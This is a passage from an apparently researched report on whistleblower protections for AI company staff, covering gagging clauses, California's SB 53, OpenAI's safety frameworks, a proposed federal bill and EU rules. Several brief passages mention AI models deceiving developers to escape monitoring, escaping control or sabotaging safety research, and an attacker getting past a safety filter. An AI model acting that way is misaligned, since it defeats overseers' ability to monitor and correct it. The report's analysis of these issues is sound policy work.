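| Let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI has an anonymous hotline and Anthropic promised an anonymous internal channel, but neither appears to have set up a route to an independent body |
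| Support a culture of open criticism | Companies say they do, but outsiders cannot easily check |
| Do not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | No leading company appears to have agreed |

Anthropic had used similar terms in its severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

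The last request was the most ambitious because it would have let staff publish evidence as well as opinions. Companies understandably object that a test report showing that a model can help make a weapon may help someone make one. But a company could promise not to punish staff who publish the conclusion and leave out the method.

In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can break the rule through the wording of a contract alone. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over its confidentiality statements, although the agency knew of no employee who had kept quiet because of them. In 2023 it fined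 Monolith Resources, a private company, $225,000 for making departing staff give up whistleblower rewards, so being private would not by itself exempt OpenAI from the rule.

The SEC has not announced any action on the OpenAI complaint. Its investigations are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has dropped the case. Five senators wrote to Altman that July asking him to confirm that OpenAI had removed any terms that penalised staff for raising concerns. A successful complaint would probably lead to a fine and new contract wording. It would not protect someone who told a newspaper about a dangerous model, because the rule covers only reports to the SEC about securities law.

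### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

On 21 October 2026 the BBC published an interview with Sofia Liguori, a London research engineer who had just resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries. She said her contract banned her from criticising Google for life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had resigned earlier that month, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures, IBTimes UK reported.

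Kirsch also said he had objected to the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September, and that nothing had changed. After the two researchers spoke out, other UK staff found the same clause in their contracts, and dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform. On 30 October a Google executive told staff the company would not enforce it against people who left. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had "recently" removed from new hires' contracts the part that applies after employment.

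Public criticism seems to have achieved in nine days what Kirsch's formal complaint had not. But "recently" is vague, and Google may have changed the terms for new hires before the interview.

New hires still may not disparage Google while they work there, and existing contracts have not changed. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that current staff want Google to remove the clause from their contracts too. An amended contract would protect them better than a promise not to enforce the clause. Under English law, a company usually cannot sue someone who relied on such a promise, but it can often withdraw the promise for the future by giving reasonable notice. On 1 December Steinhorn reported that Google was looking to amend existing contracts retroactively, but Google does not appear to have confirmed this.

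Liguori told Steinhorn that she had found no other leading AI lab with such a restrictive clause, but long restrictions may be spreading elsewhere in the industry. NewsBreak's *Big Tech Insiders Say Legal Now Prices Risk, Not Law* describes a memo in which senior staff at the British arms of large technology companies say that job offers increasingly depend on signing non-disclosure agreements, some of them lifelong.

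### What the law makes void

Section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer "in so far as" it seeks to stop a protected disclosure, so the rest of the clause may still be valid. A protected disclosure must contain information that the worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to someone's health or safety, or another failure listed in the Act.

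Liguori told the BBC that Google's military work made her "ashamed to work at Google", according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. That is an opinion, so section 43J probably does not protect it by itself. Kirsch said that Google seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon used its AI and could see little of that use, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. This is closer to information about a danger, but he would still have to connect it to a failure on the list.

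The law also makes it harder to go to a journalist than to a manager or regulator. A worker must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, act reasonably, and not act for personal gain. In most cases, the worker must also have already raised substantially the same matter with the employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. Kirsch's September disclosure may help him only in part, because it was about the clause, while his public criticism was mainly about military work.

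The Act may also fail to protect staff who worry about unlikely disasters. It covers health or safety that is "likely to be endangered", and in *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about a suspected breach of a legal duty, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" as "probable". If a tester thinks a model has a 5 per cent chance of helping someone start an epidemic, Google could argue that the harm is improbable. The tester could reply that a 5 per cent chance of an epidemic already endangers people. That seems the better argument, but it might not win.

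The United States has no general equivalent of section 43J. A whistleblower lawyer quoted in Tech Worker Handbook's *Non-Disclosure Agreements (NDAs)* says a contract cannot take away the right to speak to regulators. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also protects people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board ruled that employers may not offer staff severance agreements with broad bans on criticism, but the ruling does not cover most supervisors and managers. These rules give little help to a tester who wants to warn the public about a model that breaks no law. A bill in Congress would protect reports of some AI dangers from such contract terms.

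### Why a void clause can still keep people quiet

Suppose a former tester at an American company has $2 million in vested shares, which a clause in her contract would take away if she criticised the company. She is 90 per cent sure that a court would refuse to enforce the clause. If she speaks, she still has a 10 per cent chance of losing the shares, an expected loss of $200,000, and she may have to pay lawyers even if she wins. Because she bears all the risk and the public gets most of the benefit from her warning, she may sensibly stay silent even though she thinks the clause is probably void.

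Creating this fear costs the company almost nothing, because it need not sue anyone. If it never sues, no court will rule that the clause is void. Zelda Perkins, who broke a non-disclosure agreement with the film producer Harvey Weinstein, argues in *It's not just celebrities like Russell Brand* that unenforceable gagging terms work in England because most people cannot afford the long process of testing them in court. A DeepMind employee suspected that Google's clause, if it was unenforceable, was there "to basically intimidate people".

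Legal advice can reduce the fear of speaking out. One participant in the online discussion *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* suggested publishing a legal argument against the OpenAI agreements, so that former staff would be more willing to speak. Another replied that these were well-paid people who could hire their own lawyers. Both points are reasonable, but a published analysis reaches people who would never ask a lawyer because they assume the contract is enforceable as written.

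### What an individual arbitration clause adds

An individual arbitration clause keeps a dispute over a ban on criticism out of public view and away from a jury. An arbitrator's ruling doesn't bind later arbitrators, and American courts will rarely overturn it just because the arbitrator misread the law. If one former employee proves that the company's standard ban is void, her colleagues may never hear of it, and each would have to argue the point again in a separate case.

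Staff may also be unable to share the cost of bringing claims. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the US Supreme Court allowed employers to require staff to bring their claims individually. If 500 people signed the same exit agreement with such a clause, they could need to bring 500 separate cases.

Arbitration can also silence someone quickly. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, published a critical memoir in March 2025. Within days Meta, Facebook's parent company, persuaded an emergency arbitrator to order her to stop promoting it, citing a non-disparagement clause in her severance agreement. The arbitrator did not rule on whether the book was true. The publisher, which had not signed such an agreement, kept selling the book. Meta later demanded $111 million and her permanent silence, according to Doctorow (2026), in *Zuckerberg's increasingly bizarre war on whistleblowers*.

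Arbitration clauses do not stop a regulator from bringing its own case, as the Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002). Employers also cannot force whistleblower claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act into arbitration. That law protects staff at listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, so Anthropic's employees gained this protection when the company listed. In Britain, the Employment Rights Act generally voids terms that keep staff out of an employment tribunal, where hearings are normally public.

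### What companies' whistleblowing policies promise

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. It explains how staff can report problems, prohibits retaliation against those who do, and states that they may go to government agencies such as the SEC. According to AIWI, in January 2026 OpenAI was still the only major AI company that had published its full policy. Anthropic had shared details of its own and promised to publish the rest.

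AIWI doubts that OpenAI's ban on retaliation is legally binding. It also found no clear separation between the people who handle reports and the company's lawyers, personnel staff and executives. If a company's lawyers run an investigation, the company may claim in court that the findings are confidential legal advice, so an employee who reported a danger and then lost her job might never see them.

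The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, scored them on whether they say publicly that their contracts allow staff to report safety concerns. It gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent such reports. OpenAI and Google scored 7, while Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0 because they had disclosed no such protection. Google received its score months before Kirsch published a clause that, by his account, had no exception for protected disclosures. The scores are based on companies' public statements, which may not match their contracts.

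### From speaking out to stopping a release

The researchers Liguori and Kirsch objected to a deployment decision, Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Their criticism helped change how Google treats people who leave, but there is no public sign that it changed the agreement. Google had no duty to reconsider the agreement in response to their objections, however freely they could speak.

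People with power over releases may depend on what staff tell them. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a launch, and California's attorney general can go to court, but neither can respond to a failed test that nobody has told them about. Staff who want to use their collective power also need to share information with each other, as DeepMind's union organisers do. Liguori had helped organise protests inside the company for a year before she resigned. HR NEWS reported that she had come to think petitions were not enough: "We should have gone on strike this year."

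## California's SB 53 and safety rules the state can enforce

In California, AI company staff can take safety concerns to an official who may be able to act on them, Attorney General Rob Bonta. A state law, SB 53, lets him seek fines from a large AI developer that breaks its own safety framework, and it protects certain employees who tell him about serious dangers. The law gives staff no say over a release, and much of its force depends on what the company chose to write in its framework.

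### The duty to publish a framework and follow it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a scale that only the biggest developers reach. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

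A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside testers, and the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company follows the framework. The company must also explain how it reviews test results before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outsiders took part.

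The framework rules cover only catastrophic risks, meaning those where a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes a chatbot that harms its users one at a time, even if it harms many of them.

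SB 53 leaves most of a safety framework's content to the company, so a framework that lets the CEO overrule every safety adviser can satisfy the law. But a company could also use the law to give its safety staff more power. If its framework said that no model may go on sale without the safety lead's signature, a release without that signature would break state law, whereas violating an ordinary company policy would not.

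### Penalties and amendments

Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A tester who sees her company break its framework can report it to the attorney general, but she cannot sue over the breach. Employees can sue only if the company retaliates against them, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

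A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. A company that earned $10 million a day from a new model would make that much in under two and a half hours. The law does not specify whether a skipped test counts as one violation or a new one each day the model stays on sale. The bad publicity and release of internal documents from a lawsuit would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

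The company can amend its framework without anyone's consent. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this rule would let a company drop a test on 1 June, release the model on 2 June and publish the change on 1 July. A court might hold the company to the version that was public on the release date, but none has ruled on the question.

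SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that quietly dropped a test would therefore have to be careful about what it claimed at launch.

### Which staff may report a danger

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The definition plainly covers someone who tests models for biological dangers, but it might not cover someone who works on governance and forecasting, as Daniel Kokotajlo did at OpenAI.

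SB 53 protects covered employees who report, with reasonable cause for their belief, that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's rules on frameworks, incidents and public statements. The first protection is unusually broad because it covers dangers that break no law. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter had complained that reports of such dangers were unprotected.

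SB 53 protects a covered employee's reports only if she makes them to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The company may not punish her for such a report or use a contract to prevent it. These recipients do not include journalists or California's Office of Emergency Services, which collects incident reports from companies and the public. However, the state's general whistleblower statute protects reports of lawbreaking to any government agency.

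When Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face breach, his office encouraged anyone with relevant information to contact it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). SB 53 would protect a covered OpenAI employee who did so if her report met the tests above.

Large developers must also give covered employees an internal channel for anonymously reporting what they believe in good faith to be a danger or a violation. The company must give the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in a report.

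That could help directors who would otherwise hear only what management chose to tell them. But a quarterly summary may arrive after the release it concerns. It also isn't entirely clear which directors must receive it. OpenAI names a subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, as responsible for complying with SB 53, and might argue that reports need not go to the parent company's board. A court would have reason to reject that argument, since the legislature instructed courts to interpret the law liberally.

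If the company retaliates against an employee for her report, she can sue. She has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

She can also ask for a temporary order before trial, for example to get her job back. She only has to show reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her legal fees.

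### Three reports of the same danger

In a hypothetical case, a large developer in San Francisco promises in its framework that outside biologists will test a model's safeguards before release. In May the company cancels the test, although internal results suggest the model gives expert-level help in making a virus. A risk evaluator, a product engineer and a freelance contractor who writes test questions each email the vice president for safety. By June the company has fired the evaluator and the engineer and ended the contractor's engagement.

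The evaluator is a covered employee because assessing this kind of risk is her job. SB 53 would protect her if she reported either the danger or the cancelled test. She could also use the anonymous channel, but that might make it harder to prove later that the company knew the report was hers.

The engineer probably isn't covered, unless her work includes managing such risks. She has to rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower statute, which Smith (2026) says applies to almost every employer in the state. It protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. That includes reports that a developer has breached its own published safety policy, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for AI company staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

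The result may therefore depend on what she wrote in her email. If she wrote only that the model was too dangerous to release, she may not have reported a breach of the law. If she added that the company had cancelled a test its framework promised, she has a much better claim. She could then seek damages, a $10,000 civil penalty and her lawyers' fees, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). The company would face the same burden of proof as in the evaluator's case, and she too could ask for a temporary order. She could instead complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, generally within a year, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*.

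The contractor is in the worst position, because both statutes protect only employees. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Her best argument may be that she was legally an employee. California generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company can show, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business. An AI developer would struggle to show that testing AI models falls outside its usual business, though some kinds of work are exempt from the rule.

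| | Risk evaluator | Product engineer | Outside contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for reporting the danger alone | Yes | Probably not | No, unless she is legally an employee |
| Protection for reporting the cancelled test | Yes | Yes | No, unless she is legally an employee |
| Right to the anonymous channel and monthly updates | Yes | No | No, unless she is legally a covered employee |
| What she could obtain | A temporary order, damages and lawyers' fees | Much the same, if she reported a breach of the law | Probably only what her contract provides |

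None of the three could make the company run the test. Bonta could seek a fine for the broken promise, but probably long after the launch.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

If a company promises less in its framework, the state has less to enforce and staff have fewer breaches to report. OpenAI has designated its May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework as the framework SB 53 requires, while its older Preparedness Framework remains company policy. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a "watered-down version" of the old one.

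| Subject | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Applies to models that OpenAI uses internally | Mainly covers released models; covers internal ones "in some cases", for the risk that they get around oversight |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will work with outside testers if it judges that a deployment warrants it | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts |
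| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses threats, whether a model has crossed a threshold, and whether safeguards are sufficient | Gives recommendations that inform OpenAI's written justification for accepting the risk |
| Models at the highest danger level | OpenAI stops further development | No express stop; OpenAI may approve further development if it finds the remaining risk acceptable |

The gap on internal use matters most, because the Hugging Face breach came from internal testing. SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI's framework covers almost nothing about internal use beyond that one example. Bonta could argue that it therefore fails to comply. OpenAI could reply that the law requires only a description of its approach, and that it has provided one.

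The older text also lets OpenAI decide when to involve outsiders, so the two documents differ less on outside testing than the critics suggest. The new document weakens the Safety Advisory Group's role more, because the group's recommendations become only one source of advice alongside outside experts, "as available and appropriate". It also refers to the old appendix on decision-making, but it is unclear whether that makes the appendix enforceable.

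The new document is stronger in some respects. It covers harmful manipulation, such as the use of AI to interfere in elections, which the Preparedness Framework does not track. OpenAI also promises in it not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. Bonta can enforce that promise, but he would find a breach hard to prove because OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable.

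When it announced the new framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. There is a reasonable case for keeping the two documents separate, because a company that risks a fine for every ambitious promise may stop making them. A voluntary document at least lets it publish higher standards.

But an OpenAI employee who discovers a breach of the Preparedness Framework now has a weaker legal claim. She would have to show that the breach also violated the new framework, created a catastrophic danger, or made one of OpenAI's public statements misleading, and each of these is harder to prove than that a test was skipped.

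OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the new framework, and the Safety Advisory Group is one of several bodies that can propose them. Material changes go to the nonprofit's safety committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight". That wording doesn't clearly give either body the power to reject a change, although the committee might have that power through its approval right under the agreement with California.

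### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The best-known allegation that a company broke SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect, before OpenAI had published the new framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the framework then required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

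OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were needed only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It said the model had shown no such autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

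Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the framework was clear and that OpenAI had failed to follow it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. That criticism seems fair, because a company that can interpret its own rules after a launch has a lot of freedom to ignore them. Good faith might not protect OpenAI, because SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith but has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. An honest mistake might still lead to a smaller fine.

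Outsiders could not easily settle the technical question because they could not see everything that OpenAI's experts had seen. A tester who had disagreed internally could have given the attorney general valuable evidence. His office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that it had brought a case over the release.

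### Why SB 53 fits the Hugging Face breach poorly

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's two claims over the Hugging Face breach are for unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53 penalties. SB 53's definitions may help explain why. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it injures or kills someone, and nobody appears to have been hurt. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI may therefore not have had to report the breach to the state under SB 53. The unfair competition and nuisance laws also let Bonta seek court orders to change how OpenAI works, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines.

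Attorney General Bonta described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. His office also said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it is monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California for a stricter law that would require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Neither requirement would give staff new rights. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who thinks the rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that would struggle to afford compliance,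 but that they may be necessary anyway.

### New York, Illinois and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen note that it requires more detailed frameworks than SB 53 and gives companies 72 hours to report incidents instead of 15 days, but is otherwise quite similar. It does not appear to include SB 53's protections for staff. New York's general whistleblower statute provides much of the missing protection, because it covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety as well as breaches of the law. It also protects many independent contractors, so the freelancer in the San Francisco example might have had a better claim in New York.

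Illinois's SB 315 centres on outside audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* lists it with the California and New York laws as a model for the federal rules that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. It is unclear whether SB 315 gives staff any right of their own. An audit could still help them if the auditor interviewed testers privately and took their concerns to the board.

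The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it, committing their companies to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The accord also provides for a board committee and an outside auditor. Staff could warn either body, but press accounts mention no right to be heard by them.

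| Measure | Who can enforce it | Rights for internal staff |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The attorney general; covered employees in retaliation cases | Protected reports and an anonymous channel for covered employees |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state | Apparently none of its own, but the general whistleblower law applies |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The state | Unclear |
| White House accord | Nobody | None reported |

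SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activities, so it would offer little to a tester worried about how the Pentagon uses a model. In 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. An order cannot repeal SB 53, but Congress could override the law. If it did, employees in California would probably still be protected by the general whistleblower statute, but a company that broke its own safety framework might no longer be breaking any law they could cite.

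## The proposed federal whistleblower act and the European rules

A whistleblower bill now before Congress would protect AI company staff in every state. It could protect an employee who reports a serious danger from a model even if the company has broken no law. The European Union's rules cover more kinds of people, but only when they report a breach of EU law. Since August 2026, that has included breaches of the EU's AI Act.

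### Who could report, and what

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792) in the U.S. Senate in 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu sponsored the House version, H.R.3460, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Chris Coons's office.

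The Senate bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. California's SB 53 protects only employees who deal with serious safety risks, so the product engineer and the freelance contractor in the San Francisco example would be better protected under the federal bill.

Staff could report any breach of federal law connected with developing, releasing or using AI, and any security lapse that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. The broadest provision covers a company's failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. In each case, an employee would be protected if her belief was reasonable, even if it turned out to be wrong.

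She could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, she could tell her supervisor, or anyone else working for her employer who she reasonably believes has authority to deal with the problem. The bill doesn't protect reports to journalists. It also might not protect a report to Anthropic's trustees, who don't work for Anthropic, or to Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee but sits only on the nonprofit's board, even though Kolter may be the person best placed to delay an OpenAI release.

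### From the Labor Department to court

An employee who suffers retaliation would first file a complaint with the Labor Department. The bill borrows its procedure from a 2000 law that protects airline staff who report safety problems. The burden of proof would be the same as under SB 53. If the department does not reach a final decision within 180 days, and the employee has not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

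She should treat 90 days as the real time limit. The airline law allows only that long for the initial complaint, S.1792 adopts its rules without setting a different deadline, and she cannot sue unless she has filed that complaint. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) highlights a six-year period for claims, but that period applies to the lawsuit.

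If she wins, she gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her lawyers' fees. No contract can waive these rights, and an individual arbitration clause cannot keep her out of court. The company pays no separate fine, and she receives no reward for her information.

### Progress in Congress

S.1792 went to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee, whose chairman is Bill Cassidy, not Grassley. In a letter, 22 groups urged Cassidy to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

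Grassley has tried two ways around the committee. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, thought this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. But in July Senate Democrats blocked debate on the bill over spending levels and military action involving Iran, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

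In late September Grassley sought unanimous consent for S.1792. Unanimous consent can pass a bill quickly, but a single senator can block it (KUNC, *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work*, 2026). On 5 November Legal 500 described the bill as still pending.

The Great American AI Act, a broader House proposal, offered staff less protection. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published it as a discussion draft in June 2026. Section 113 would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal AI law, with remedies that include double back pay, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office. The summary does not mention reports of dangers that break no law.

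The sponsors may have dropped even that section. They have since divided the draft into separate bills and put the main safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office lists no whistleblower section, though another of the bills may contain one. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and said a combined bill could be ready for a House vote in December.

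### The European directive

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety and data protection. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that Act from 2 August 2026. A directive works through national laws, so a researcher in Paris relies on the French law that implements it. DeepMind's London staff cannot use it, because Britain left the EU before the deadline for putting it into national law.

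The directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, volunteers, job applicants, shareholders and the staff of suppliers. They may report inside the company or go straight to an authority. They may also go public if the authority fails to act in time, or if they reasonably believe the breach could pose an imminent danger to the public. Once a person shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for other reasons.

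In November 2025, the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened an online channel for reports. Staff can use it to report and to answer officials' follow-up questions anonymously. For roughly the first eight months, however, the directive did not protect someone who reported only a breach of the AI Act. Anonymity was the main safeguard in that period, and it is weak when only a few people have seen the test result being reported.

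### One dangerous but lawful release

Suppose a company plans to release a model that is very good at breaking into hospital computers. The company has run every test it promised and added a filter to block requests for such attacks. An evaluator finds that a patient attacker gets past the filter in one attempt out of twenty. Her manager reads her results, decides the risk is acceptable and keeps the launch date. She warns a government authority, and the company dismisses her.

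If she works in the United States, she probably cannot point to a law that forbids the release, but S.1792 could still protect her. Her evidence concerns one model and one weakness, so the danger looks specific, and an attack on a hospital could kill people. A general complaint that AI is advancing too fast would not qualify. She would have the most trouble meeting the requirement that the company failed to respond appropriately, because it did build a filter.

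In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for the whistleblower group AIWI, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) call this requirement unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They fear that she would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, "however cosmetic". They may overstate the burden, because the bill protects reports of conduct that she "reasonably believes" to be a violation. She would then need only a good reason to think the filter inadequate, such as her one-in-twenty result. But no court has interpreted the phrase, so she would have to decide whether to speak without knowing how a judge would read it. Gitau and colleagues propose deleting the requirement, which would leave a test that federal employees have used for decades.

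If the evaluator works in Dublin, she has to connect the danger to a breach of EU law. The AI Act makes this easier because it requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". She could tell the AI Office that a filter that fails one time in twenty does not reduce the risk enough. If she has reasonable grounds for that belief, the directive protects her even if the office later decides that the company complied. But it does not protect her if she accepts that the company has met all its legal duties and thinks the law is too weak.

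So the two regimes differ less for an ordinary product launch than their wording suggests. They differ more for dangers outside the AI Act, which excludes systems built solely for military use and much of the research and testing done before a model goes on the market. An employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face breach might have had no AI Act violation to report. National law can fill some of these gaps. Ireland's whistleblower statute, for example, also covers likely dangers to health or safety.

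| | Federal bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Danger that breaks no law | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | No, unless national law adds it |
| Breach of the law | Federal law only | EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act |
| Evaluator employed by another organisation | Probably not against the AI company | Generally yes |
| Report to the press | No | In limited circumstances |
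| Rights that a contract can waive | None | None |

### Evaluators, state laws and shares

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to fill several gaps. Two of the four authors, Karl Koch and Abra Ganz, advised on the AI Office's reporting channel.

AI companies often let outside organisations test a model before release, sometimes through an unpaid partnership. A researcher at such an organisation might discover that the AI company published only its favourable results. S.1792 would stop her own employer from punishing her for reporting this, but not the AI company, because it does not employ or pay her. The AI company could end her access to its models, and perhaps the whole partnership. The AIWI analysis recommends covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. That would not help researchers who probe a public model uninvited, and Sayidali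 and colleagues worry that companies can cut off or sue these researchers.

The bill's legal-violation provision also leaves out breaches of state law, although the main American rules on AI safety come from California and New York. An employee who told the Labor Department that her company had skipped a test required by SB 53 would have a federal claim only if she could also show a substantial danger or a breach of federal law. The analysis proposes adding state AI laws to the provision. The FRONTIER Act would close much of this gap by requiring companies under federal law to follow their own safety frameworks, while barring states from imposing new obligations on the same subjects. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* suggests the simpler change of protecting reports that a company has broken its internal safety rules.

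The bill provides double back pay but does not specify whether that includes shares. According to the AIWI analysis, Anthropic's engineers report median pay of about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 per cent is equity. If shares are excluded, an engineer who receives half of that pay in equity would get about $557,000 for a year of double back pay. That would only replace her normal pay for the year, and would not compensate her for the shares she expected to receive in later years. A court might award more as damages, but the law on unvested shares is unsettled, so AIWI asks Congress to include them expressly.

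Several of the other proposals would change the odds in a dispute:

| Proposed amendment | Effect |
|---|---|
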